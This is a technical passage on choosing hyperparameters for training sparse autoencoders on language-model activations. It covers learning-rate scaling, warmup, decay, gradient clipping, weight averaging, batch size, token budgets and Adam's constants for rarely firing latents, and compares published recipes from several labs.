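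These uses all go back to one set of sweeps, so they are not independent endorsements. Mudide and colleagues and Pach and colleagues both used dictionary_learning. According to the header of that library's TopK trainer, significant portions of it come from EleutherAI's code, which roughly follows OpenAI's recipe.

Sparsify's default also shows how the rule can fail when the input dimension changes. By default, the library makes each dictionary a fixed multiple of its input size. In GPT-2, the activations inside an MLP layer have 3,072 coordinates and an attention output has 768, so the MLP dictionary gets four times as many latents and half the learning rate. OpenAI's rule accounts for $n$ but not $d$. Norton's experiments suggest that the highest safe rate is inversely proportional to $d$, which by itself would cut the rate to a quarter. The halved default may therefore be too high for the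 MLP dictionary, although Norton's evidence on SAEs is thin.

Two published sets of dictionaries each span a wide range of widths at a single learning rate: Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections, which use JumpReLU, and chanind-goodfire's BatchTopK grid. The BatchTopK grid covers the same range as the worked example, from 32,768 to 524,288 latents. Its listed rate is 3×10⁻⁴, which the square-root rule would have lowered to 7.5×10⁻⁵ at the largest width. Keeping the rate fixed could have done moderate harm that the flat probing scores don't show, and a rate that was increasingly too high might have contributed to the growing error on rare, large inputs. The grid includes no second learning rate at any width, so nobody can separate the effect of the rate from that of the width.

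Anthropic's January 2025 recipe for JumpReLU, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses scaling laws to adjust the learning rate. Anyone retesting the square-root rule with this design would have to match L0 across widths, because the same λ can give a different L0 in a wider dictionary.

None of these projects compares several learning rates at several widths for BatchTopK or nested dictionaries, so using the square-root rule there is an extrapolation from TopK. The extrapolation is fairly safe for BatchTopK, since the average number of active latents is still $k$. It is less clear whether the rule works for nested dictionaries. Chanind-goodfire's Matryoshka SAEs contain dictionaries of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and the first 2,048 latents belong to all three. The rule gives a learning rate four times higher for the smallest dictionary than for the largest, so a single rate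 can't match both.

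## Warmup, decay, gradient clipping and weight averaging

A learning rate from a sweep or a scaling rule applies to the main part of a run. Many recipes use a lower rate at the start (warmup), at the end (decay) or both, and some also limit the size of the gradients (clipping) or average the weights over many steps. The direct evidence on these four techniques is one informal comparison of warmup and a few sentences about the other three in an OpenAI appendix.

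### Warmup at the start of a run

The size of Adam's first update does not depend on the size of the gradient. After one step the corrected averages are $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$, so $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ is +1 or −1, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is mostly noise. The average of squared gradients takes about 1,000 steps to settle, and warmup keeps the updates small until then. Ordinary networks can usually recover from a bad early step, but in a sparse autoencoder such a step can kill latents, which seldom become active again.

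A typical warmup lasts 1,000 steps. If the learning rate rises linearly from zero, the first 50 steps add up to about 1.3 full-size steps. Google DeepMind's version starts at 10% of the final rate and follows a cosine curve, so its first 50 steps add up to about 5 full-size steps. Norton found that most of the latents that died during training at a rate of 10⁻³ died within the first 50 steps, so either version could have prevented many of these deaths. But if the full rate is too high, warmup only delays them until the rate has risen.

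The only published comparison of SAE training with and without warmup is in Arthur Conmy's *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*. Conmy trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, with and without a 1,000-step cosine warmup from a tenth of the normal learning rate. The runs with warmup recovered noticeably more of the language model's loss, even though the runs without it had trained for longer. He measured only L0 and loss recovered. He also applied warmup both at the start of training and after each reset of dead latents, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

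Conmy's learning rate was also high, at 1.2×10⁻³. His warmup began at 1.2×10⁻⁴, already above the full rate of 7×10⁻⁵ that Google DeepMind later used. On GPT-2 small, 50 full steps at Conmy's rate could move a typical weight by 1.7 times its own size, compared with a tenth of its size at Google DeepMind's rate. His result is therefore weak evidence that a run at 7×10⁻⁵ needs warmup.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used warmup anyway for their JumpReLU comparisons, starting at a learning rate of 7×10⁻⁶, and *Gemma Scope* (2024) kept the same schedule. Neither paper reports a run without warmup. Conmy co-authored this Google DeepMind work, so its use of warmup does not independently support his finding.

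Large runs have also kept most latents alive without warmup. Gao and colleagues generally used none. On GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell in runs that used the auxiliary loss, matched encoder and decoder directions at the start, or both, and early deaths matter less when latents can recover. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe also lists no learning-rate warmup, though it does ramp up λ, and it left fewer than 1% of latents dead. The example run in *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's SAELens tutorial, uses no warmup.

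*Specialization after Generalization* (2025) takes the opposite view and uses a 5,000-step warmup to keep latents from switching off early and staying off. Its results don't isolate the effect of warmup, because the same recipe also gradually lowers the number of active latents from 128 to 16 and adds an extra loss for inactive latents.

Warmup can't help latents that are dead before the first step, as nearly all were in the AlphaFold3 dictionary of Simon and colleagues. Those latents need centred data instead.

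Warmup reduces training only slightly in a long run. In Google DeepMind's 8-billion-token runs, it loses the equivalent of about 450 steps at the full learning rate, out of nearly 2 million. But with batches as large as OpenAI's, a billion tokens last only about 7,600 steps, so a 1,000-step warmup would take up 13% of the run.

### Renewed warmup after resets

Conmy reset dead latents after 20,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps. Each time, he cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value and raised it again over 1,000 steps. Google DeepMind did the same with its first gated SAEs. The resets usually raised the loss recovered, but they caused a large temporary jump in L0, so the rest of the dictionary had to adjust to the new latents.

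Adam's bias correction gives another reason for small steps at this point. Suppose the training code clears the two running averages for a reset latent but leaves the global step count alone. After 20,000 steps, the correction for averages that start at zero has faded to almost nothing. The latent's first update then has size

$$\alpha\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}},$$

which is 3.2α with the usual constants. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the step grows to about 6.6α over the next dozen updates. With β₁ = 0, which Google DeepMind used, the first update is 32α. Cutting the rate to a tenth brings these figures down to 0.3α, 0.7α and 3.2α.

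Resetting the step count for those latents would fix this more directly, without slowing the other latents. Conmy did not compare the two methods. Later designs mostly avoid the problem because they revive dead latents through an extra loss or because few of their latents die. Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped resets and the renewed warmup that went with them for their JumpReLU and TopK SAEs.

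### What decay does

Under the noise estimate that could explain the square-root rule, the variance of a weight's jitter is proportional to the learning rate α, and therefore so is the extra reconstruction error the jitter causes. Decaying α at the end of a run reduces both.

Schedules differ in how much movement they give up. The table ignores warmup.

| Schedule | Average rate, as a share of the peak | Part of the run below a tenth of the peak |
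|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | none |
| Linear to zero over the last 20% | 90% | last 2% |
| Linear to zero over the final third | 83% | last 3% |
| Cosine to zero over the whole run | 50% | last 20% |

A cosine schedule that decays from 6×10⁻⁴ to zero has the same average learning rate as a constant schedule at 3×10⁻⁴. Comparing the two schedules at the same peak would partly compare different average learning rates, so a fair test requires tuning the peak separately for each.

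Rare latents may not benefit much from a short learning-rate decay. With 200,000 steps and batches of 4,096 tokens, a decay over the last 20% of training covers about 164 million tokens. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens gets a gradient from about 16 of those tokens, while the learning rate keeps falling.

### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about decay

Anthropic's 2024 recipe and its January 2025 update both lower the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules, found that none consistently reduced the number of tokens needed to converge, and kept the rate constant. They don't say which schedules they tried or how large the differences were.

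Different stopping rules explain much of the apparent conflict. Anthropic uses scaling laws to fix the length of a run in advance, so it knows when to start the decay and has a strong reason to minimize the loss at the end of the run. Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens it took for the loss to stop falling. Decay works poorly with that measure because nobody knows beforehand when the run will end, and because the loss can also stop falling when the learning rate gets too low.

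The best learning rate for a run trained to convergence is also about a quarter of the best rate for a run trained to a compute budget, so decay has only about a quarter as much jitter error to remove. OpenAI also averaged its weights over recent steps, which removes some of the same jitter.

One OpenAI anecdote suggests that decay does help at the higher rate. When Gao and colleagues lowered the learning rate of an SAE they had been training for a compute budget, the number of dead latents fell, though they give no figures. This is plausibly because smaller steps killed fewer latents while the auxiliary loss kept reviving others. If so, counting dead latents just before the decay would make the finished dictionary look worse than it is.

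Neither laboratory has published the comparison needed to settle the question, between runs with and without learning-rate decay that use the same compute budget and the best learning rate for each setup.

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 adopt a learning rate schedule without reporting a test of it. Ahmed and colleagues and *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) decay the learning rate over the last 20% of training, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso decay it over the final third. Beattie and colleagues use a cosine decay to zero, as does Stevens in his practical notes, *Training SAEs*. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also uses a cosine schedule.

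Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, kept the learning rate constant after a 1,000-step warmup, and at most 3 of 16,384 latents were dead at the recorded checkpoints. So a dictionary can keep nearly all its latents alive without decay, at least with an auxiliary loss and a width this small. Li's runs don't show whether decay would have lowered the reconstruction error.

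Some recipes take a learning rate tuned for one schedule and use it with another. Mudide and colleagues set their learning rate with OpenAI's square-root rule, which comes from runs at a constant rate, and then decayed it over the last 20% of training. This lowers the average rate by only 10%, so it probably does little harm. Cosine decay to zero over the whole run would halve the average rate and could leave a short run undertrained.

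### Gradient clipping

Clipping compares the length of the whole gradient $g$, taken over all parameters together, with a limit $c$ and shrinks it if it is longer:

$$g \leftarrow g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right).$$

Gradient clipping directly limits the step size in plain gradient descent. Adam already limits its steps, so clipping matters mainly when some batches have much larger gradients than others.

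Suppose one batch produces a gradient 100 times the usual size. With the usual constants, Adam's average gradient jumps to about 10 times its usual size, and its average squared gradient to about 11 times. The next step is about 3α, and by the time the outlier has faded from the average gradient, it has moved the weight by about 30α in one direction. The average squared gradient fades far more slowly, so ordinary updates are too small for roughly the next thousand steps. If clipping first cuts the outlier to the usual size, it moves the weight by about α in total, and later updates keep their normal size.

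This account fits Gao and colleagues' results. Their GPT-4 SAEs became unstable and diverged at higher learning rates unless they clipped the gradients. Clipping substantially affected the loss at a given compute budget but not the loss at convergence. They did not use it on GPT-2 small. Compute-budget runs need the high learning rates at which a push of 30α does real damage, while convergence runs use lower rates and have time to recover. The appendix doesn't give the clipping limit or the size of the effect.

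Anthropic clips at a norm of 1 and suspected in April 2024 that a better initialization might make this unnecessary, because its starting error grew with the width of the dictionary. The growth follows from the recipe. Each encoder direction starts as a copy of its decoder direction, with some length $\ell$, and with random directions about half the latents fire. For $n$ latents and $d$ input coordinates, the initial output is then roughly

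$$\hat{x} \approx \frac{\ell^2 n}{2d}\,x .$$

With $d = 768$ and Anthropic's suggested length of $\ell = 0.1$, the SAE's initial output is 0.85 times its input at 131,072 latents, which is a good start. At a million latents, it is nearly 7 times the input, and the squared error is more than 30 times what it would be if the SAE output zero, so the first gradients are large too. Setting $\ell = \sqrt{2d/n}$ would stop the initial output from growing with the number of latents, $n$.

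Later work suggests that initialization is not the whole problem. Gao and colleagues scaled their TopK encoders so that the initial outputs matched the inputs in size, but they still needed gradient clipping on GPT-4. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe sets the encoder offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at any width, which should stop the output from growing in proportion to width. The recipe still clips gradients at 1, though Anthropic may have kept that setting without retesting it.

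Gradient clipping takes little compute and protects against rare, very large gradients. Stevens reports no problems with a limit of 1. Since the right limit depends on the scale of the inputs and the loss, it helps to log how often clipping takes effect. If it never does, the limit has no effect on training. If it shrinks almost every gradient, almost all batches contribute gradients of the same norm to Adam's averages, so the optimizer behaves differently from one that clips only rare outliers.

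### Weight averaging

An exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights is a second copy of the SAE that follows the first one slowly. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) gives the standard form,

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t ,$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the weights after step $t$. Training continues from $\theta_t$ as usual, and the average serves only as the finished SAE. Gao and colleagues used β = 0.999, which averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. They found that it allowed slightly higher learning rates and that tuning β brought no substantial benefit.

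The same noise estimate explains the tolerance. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps a weight takes to recover from a random kick, and let $T$ be the length of the average, here about 1,000 steps. The jitter left in the average is about

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\theta) \approx \operatorname{Var}(\theta)\,\frac{\tau}{\tau+T}.$$

Doubling the learning rate doubles $\operatorname{Var}(\theta)$, but it also halves $\tau$, because each step pulls the weight back twice as strongly. When $\tau$ is much shorter than $T$, the two effects cancel, and the averaged weights are about equally noisy at both rates.

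Averaging has limits, which may be why OpenAI found only a slight benefit. A rare latent receives so few gradients that its $\tau$ can far exceed 1,000 steps, and then averaging removes little of its jitter. Averaging also can't revive a latent that a high learning rate has killed or stop a run from diverging, because it doesn't change the weights being trained.

Early in training, the averaged weights perform worse than the current weights. The average starts at zero, and Gao and colleagues correct for that by dividing by $1-\beta^t$, much as Adam does. This corrects the scale of the average, but the average still lags behind the current weights. After 100 steps, it is close to the plain mean of the first 100 sets of weights, so it represents the SAE at around step 50, and the SAE is improving quickly at this stage. Later the lag grows to about 1,000 steps, which does no harm once the weights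 have almost stopped changing. Gao and colleagues therefore evaluated both the averaged and the current weights for their compute-budget results and reported the lower validation loss.

Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that averaged weights need less learning-rate decay than unaveraged ones because averaging already reduces the noise. They studied ordinary deep networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, not SAEs trained with Adam, but the reasoning carries over. Gao and colleagues used averaging in all their experiments, so their negative result on decay probably applies only to runs that also average. Copying OpenAI's constant learning rate without the averaging gives neither form of noise reduction, and a linear decay over the last 20% of training is the simplest replacement.

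## Choosing batch size and number of training tokens

With the amount of data fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps, each with a less noisy gradient.

### Critical batch size

When the batch is small, most of each gradient is noise, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps a run needs. When the batch is large, the gradient is already accurate, so doubling it again saves few steps and nearly doubles the data. The critical batch size $B_c$ marks the change between the two. A common approximation for the steps $S$ and tokens $T$ needed to reach a given loss with batches of $B$ tokens is

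$$S = S_{\min}\left(1+\frac{B_c}{B}\right), \qquad T = BS = S_{\min}\,(B+B_c),$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the number of steps a run would need with noiseless gradients. The table assumes a critical batch size of 32,768, purely for illustration.

| Batch size (tokens) | Steps, relative to the fewest possible | Tokens, relative to the fewest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 32,768 | 2 | 2 |
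| 131,072 | 1.25 | 5 |

A single critical batch size describes an SAE poorly because its latents fire at very different rates. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand gets about four gradients from a batch of 4,096 tokens and 131 from a batch of 131,072. One that fires on one token in a million appears in about one batch in 244 at the smaller size and one in eight at the larger. Even at the larger size, nearly every firing of the rare latent gets its own update, so the latent receives almost as many updates from the same number of training tokens. If every latent needs about the same number of firings for an accurate gradient, each latent's critical batch size is inversely proportional to its firing rate. A critical batch size estimated from the total loss mostly reflects the common latents.

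### From 4,096 tokens to 131,072

Anthropic used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens in April 2024 and 32,768 by January 2025. In both notes, the team said it believed its batch size was below the critical one, but it reported no measurement. The two statements are compatible, since a critical batch size above 32,768 is also above 4,096, but the design changed from ReLU to JumpReLU in between. By the formula above, a batch just under the critical size needs almost twice the minimum number of tokens.

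OpenAI used a batch size of 131,072 tokens for hardware reasons. A dictionary of 16 million latents is too large for one GPU, so Gao and colleagues split it 512 ways. The usual methods of spreading a large network over many GPUs rely on it having many layers, but an SAE has only two, which leaves few chances to overlap communication with computation. With large batches, the GPUs do more computation for each exchange of gradients, so they spend less of their time waiting.

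They also found that SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-2 small reached about the same loss at different batch sizes, provided that the other optimizer settings suited each batch size. Batch size mattered substantially for runs with a fixed compute budget, but they don't state in the appendix how large the effect was or which batch sizes did better.

The formula suggests an explanation. Above the critical batch size, a run needs more tokens to reach the same loss. Training to convergence supplies those extra tokens, but a run with a fixed budget ends with a higher loss. So a lab with many GPUs and a long run can reasonably use a batch size of 131,072, but someone with one GPU and a fixed number of GPU-hours has little reason to.

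The condition about other settings mainly concerns the learning rate. The noise estimate that could explain the 1/√n rule also implies that the best learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size while noise dominates the gradient. Raising the batch size from 4,096 to 131,072 would then multiply the best learning rate by 5.7. The rate should grow more slowly above the critical batch size, so 5.7 times the original rate is better used as the upper end of a sweep than as a prediction.

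### Where batch size changes the objective

BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $B$ tokens, which sets a shared threshold for the batch. This threshold varies less from batch to batch as $B$ grows. Suppose $k$ is 32 and, at a fixed threshold, the number of active latents per token has a standard deviation of 32. The average number per token in a batch then has a standard deviation of 25% of $k$ with 16 tokens, 1.6% with 4,096 and 0.3% with 131,072. At any batch size in common use, BatchTopK is therefore close to a fixed global threshold, and a larger batch barely changes the objective.

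Two implementation details can make the effective batch much smaller. Tokens from the same text resemble one another, so a batch from a few long texts behaves like a smaller batch of shuffled tokens. If each GPU also picks the largest activations from its own share of the batch, the effective batch is no larger than that share. When Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK, they left the effect of batch size as a question for future work.

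For JumpReLU, batch size affects how well training can estimate the threshold gradient, because the estimate uses only pre-activations inside a narrow window around the threshold. Google DeepMind's window is 0.001 wide. Suppose 1% of a latent's pre-activations are spread evenly within 0.25 of its threshold. A batch of 4,096 then has an average of 0.08 pre-activations in the window, so the threshold gets a gradient about once every 12 steps. A batch of 131,072 has an average of 2.6 pre-activations in the window.

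Training still works, probably because thresholds move so little per step that the noise averages out over many steps. The Google DeepMind team tried larger batches with the same number of tokens and saw no particular improvement. This is expected, because the same tokens produce the same number of pre-activations in the window at any batch size.

Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe uses a window 2 units wide on inputs with an average length of √d. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 numbers per activation vector, this is roughly 40 times as wide as Google DeepMind's window after adjusting for input scale. The wider window makes the gradient estimate more biased but less noisy, so the estimate should depend less on batch size. However, Anthropic uses this estimate to update every SAE parameter, whereas Google DeepMind uses it only for the thresholds, so any remaining noise affects more parameters.

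Batch size can also change which latents receive the auxiliary loss for dead latents. Gerasimov and colleagues treat a latent as dead after 20 batches without firing, which is 164,000 tokens at their batch size of 8,192. A healthy latent that fires once in a million tokens would count as dead about 85% of the time. With batches of 131,072, the limit would be 2.6 million tokens, and the same latent would count as dead about 7% of the time. Gao and colleagues avoid this by setting the limit in tokens, typically 10 million.

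### How many tokens a wider dictionary needs

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows with the width $n$ roughly as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. For a dictionary with 16 times as many latents, this gives

$$16^{0.6} \approx 5.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 16^{0.65} \approx 6.1$$

times as many tokens. If $k$ stays the same, the total number of firings grows by the same factor and is shared among 16 times as many latents. The average latent therefore learns from only about a third as many tokens as in the narrow dictionary (33% or 38%).

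Compute grows much faster than the token count because each token in the wider run also takes about 16 times as much compute. In total, the wider run needs 84 to 97 times the compute. For an increase from 32,768 to 16.8 million latents, the GPT-4 exponent gives 58 times the tokens and about 30,000 times the compute, which helps explain why OpenAI stopped training its largest dictionary before it converged.

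These exponents cannot hold indefinitely. If the token count keeps growing more slowly than the width, the number of tokens that give each latent a gradient approaches zero, and latents cannot learn without gradients. Gao and colleagues note an exception in which their TopK design has infinitely many latents with random directions and is optimal before training, because some latent already points along almost any input. They expect this effect to be negligible at realistic widths, so the exponent should eventually rise to nearly 1. At an exponent of 1, a 16-fold increase in width requires 16 times the tokens and 256 times the compute.

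The measured growth in training tokens with dictionary width may also be largely due to the learning rate. OpenAI's 1/√n rule cuts the rate to a quarter for a 16-fold wider dictionary, so weights need about four times as many steps to move the same distance. This would account for most of the 5.3-fold or 6.1-fold increase in tokens. The exponents for token count are no more certain than the learning rate rule, because both come from the same coarse sweeps.

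OpenAI's token counts may also be specific to its batch size of 131,072. If that was well above the critical batch size, the counts mostly reflect how many steps the runs needed, and less how much data the latents needed. Wider dictionaries have rarer latents, so their critical batch size is probably larger. Training with batches of 4,096 could therefore take fewer tokens at every width, but the number could grow faster with width.

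For planning, it seems sensible to assume that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows as the number of latents raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. If a dictionary of 32,768 latents converges after a billion tokens, one with 524,288 should take between 5 and 16 billion.

### Splitting a compute budget between width and steps

Anthropic chooses width and training length together. Its April 2024 notes describe a sweep over both on a four-layer language model, and Templeton and colleagues repeated the sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet. The best width and the best number of steps both grew approximately as powers of the compute budget, with width growing somewhat faster. Templeton and colleagues add that this could change at larger budgets.

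With the illustrative exponents used earlier, 0.55 for width and 0.45 for steps, a dictionary 16 times as wide gets 9.7 times as many steps, compared with the 5.3 to 6.1 times that OpenAI's law gives for convergence. The two trends can't both continue forever, because the run with the lowest loss for its budget would eventually be longer than a run to convergence. The two laboratories used different designs and language models, so the difference may mean little at the widths they tested, but it is another reason to expect OpenAI's exponent to rise at large widths.

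Minimizing the training loss for a given budget can also produce a dictionary with many dead latents. The share of dead latents grew quickly across the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 8 times as wide as the middle one but had only 4.3 times as many live latents. With the compute used to train the largest, a dictionary of 11.7 million latents could have trained for 2.9 times as many steps. It is unclear whether this smaller dictionary would have been better, since some of its latents would have died too.

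The method for counting dead latents explains little of this. Some working latents fire so rarely that they look dead in a sample of 10 million tokens. However, with up to 300 active latents per token, the average latent in the largest dictionary could fire about 90 times in that sample. A working latent would have to fire around a hundred times less often than that to have a good chance of being missed.

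Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents. Only 7% of latents were dead in OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder, which suggests that they were right, so the 65% dead-latent rate is not a general consequence of width or of budget-based training. The April notes recommend looking at the features as well as the loss, because the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and may not hold at scale.

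### What short training costs

Published SAEs have been trained on anywhere from about a hundred million to tens of billions of tokens, and the early JumpReLU comparisons used 8 billion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this data is necessary. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, and compared the shorter runs with the 500-million-token runs.

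The fraction of the language model's loss recovered differed little between these runs. For a BatchTopK dictionary with 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 80 on Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.979 with 5 million tokens, 0.985 with 50 million and 0.987 with 500 million. The differences are clearer in the unrecovered fraction, which was about 60% larger at 5 million tokens than at 500 million, and 15% larger at 50 million.

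The latents changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of each short run one-to-one with those of the 500-million-token run, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

| Language model and design | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
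| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million tokens therefore has almost none of the latents that longer training would give it, even though it reconstructs activations nearly as well. This is a serious problem for anyone studying individual latents, but it matters much less if the SAE only has to reconstruct activations.

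It is harder to say how far 29% is from the best achievable figure, because even two full-length runs differ. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Ghosh and colleagues report no comparison between two 500-million-token runs. Their runs also seem to have started from the same random weights, because in two of their three example pairs the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely by chance with thousands of latents. A shared start makes runs agree more, so a short run with a new seed would probably match even less.

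The paper is also unclear about what it varied. It describes the number of optimization steps as fixed across budgets, but says that training uses each activation once. With batches of 2,048, these can't both be true, because 5 million activations are enough for only about 2,400 steps and 500 million are enough for about 244,000.

The ReLU recipe raises the sparsity penalty λ over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended at about half the intended λ. At the strongest penalty on Gemma, the 5-million-token run had an L0 of 83, close to the full run's 84, while runs at half that penalty had an L0 of about 270. The short run therefore seems to have completed its warmup, so the code either reused activations or shortened the schedule. If it reused activations, the experiment measures the effect of having little data, and a run with both little data and few steps could do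 worse.

Training on more tokens worsened feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples because a more specific latent activates instead. With 65,536 latents and a $k$ of 80, the absorption score of BatchTopK on Gemma rose from 0.10 at 5 million tokens to 0.25 at 500 million. Across the ReLU dictionaries on Gemma, the average increase was about 0.10 and clearly significant, while the average BatchTopK increase was smaller and not significant.

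This is likely because absorption reduces the number of active latents, which the training objective rewards, so longer training produces more of it. Matryoshka dictionaries, whose nested structure discourages absorption, improved from 0.08 to 0.02 over the same range, at the same width and $k$. If absorption gets worse with training, changing the design is a better remedy than stopping early, which would also lose most of the reproducible latents.

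Ghosh and colleagues also tried training on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible, rather than sampled at random. Reconstruction was worse, but automatic explanations of latents scored better in 79% of comparisons. The gain may come from sparsity, because the BatchTopK dictionary with a $k$ of 80 had an L0 of only 51 after training on 5 million selected tokens, and sparser dictionaries tended to get better explanation scores in the same experiments. Random sampling is therefore the safer default.

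### Why longer training does not fix every latent

Gerasimov and colleagues cover a wider range with their TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of latents that were unstable across seeds fell early in training and then levelled off, so the 8% remaining at 10 billion tokens looks like a plateau. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Unfinished training can explain part of the instability, since unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones on average, but it doesn't explain the plateau. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different runs lie in much the same low-dimensional region of activation space, although their directions differ. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 shared a single plane. TopK dictionaries recovered the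 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

If many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, more tokens cannot select one of them. Consistent with this, Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, training on a random fraction of it leads to the same dictionary as training on all of it. This holds only if the objective has a single best dictionary (apart from the order of its latents) and training finds it. It therefore makes sense to stop extending a run once the share of reproducible latents stops rising, even if that share is well below 100%.

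### When extra latents go to features already found

A wide dictionary could also fail to find rare features even with unlimited data. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyse features that vary continuously in several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents or tile it with dozens, each covering a short arc. Finer tiling keeps lowering the loss a little, so the SAE can use extra latents for that instead of for new features.

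Their model treats training as a division of $n$ latents among features. Feature $i$ appears on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and has a remaining loss $L_i(n_i)$ if it gets $n_i$ latents. The best division minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = n .$$

If one latent captures a feature completely, the solution is one latent for each of the $n$ commonest features. Now suppose that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+s)}$ and that tiling lowers each feature's loss as $n_i^{-r}$. When $r$ is larger than $s$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to $n$. When $r$ is smaller, it grows only as

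$$n^{(1+r)/(1+s)},$$

and a growing share of the dictionary goes to tiling common features. In a simulation with a single continuous feature, the commonest one, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

The loss falls as a smooth power of the width in both cases, so a clean scaling law like Anthropic's or OpenAI's does not rule this out. Longer training would not help, because tiling would then be the true minimum of the objective.

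Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, but their experiments are mostly reassuring. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents, with an $r$ of about 0.05. When they also let the strength of the feature vary, which is more realistic, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension.

Their estimate of $s$ seems too high. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the firing rates of latents fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an $s$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1+s), so $s$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26. At those values, a new feature is always worth more than finer tiling. This calculation assumes that each latent corresponds to one feature, which absorption and tiling would both violate.

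Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with almost identical decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues found between 10 and 100 latents in some Gemma Scope dictionaries with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. They examined these latents in one dictionary and found that every such neighbour was dead. Near-copies were much more common in an SAE on the image model Inception-v1, but they could be plain duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

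## Adam's betas, epsilon and stored averages when latents fire rarely

Kingma and Ba recommended β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸ as Adam's defaults after testing on ordinary machine-learning problems. A rare latent can go hundreds of steps without a gradient, and these constants then have quite different effects.

### How far one firing moves a rare latent

Take a latent that fires on one token in a million, trained with batches of 4,096 tokens. About one batch in 244 carries a gradient for it. Suppose that these batches are evenly spaced, $P$ steps apart, and that a given weight has the same gradient $g$ each time. Right after a firing, Adam's average of squared gradients holds a share of this firing plus what remains of the earlier ones:

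$$v = (1-\beta_2)\,g^2\left(1+\beta_2^{P}+\beta_2^{2P}+\dots\right) = \frac{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}{1-\beta_2^{P}} .$$

With β₂ = 0.999 and $P$ = 244, $v$ is 0.0046 $g^2$ and its square root is 0.068 $g$. If β₁ = 0, the numerator of Adam's update is $g$, so the weight moves by α/0.068, or 14.7 times the learning rate, in one step and then stays still for 243 steps.

With β₁ = 0.9, the average gradient is 0.1 $g$ just after the firing and shrinks by 10% per step. The latent moves 1.5 learning rates in the first step and completes half its movement after 7 steps and 90% after 22. The total is still about 14.7 learning rates, because 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1 and $v$ hardly changes in so short a time. So β₁ determines how quickly the latent moves after an isolated firing, but not the total distance.

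With β₂ = 0.999, the distance is roughly √P learning rates when the gap of P steps is well under 1,000. For longer gaps it approaches 1/√(1−β₂), or 31.6, learning rates, which is Kingma and Ba's upper bound on a single step when β₁ = 0.

| Latent fires on one token in | Gap at batch 4,096 | Movement per firing | Gap at batch 131,072 | Movement per firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25 steps | 5.0α | 1.4 steps | 1.2α |
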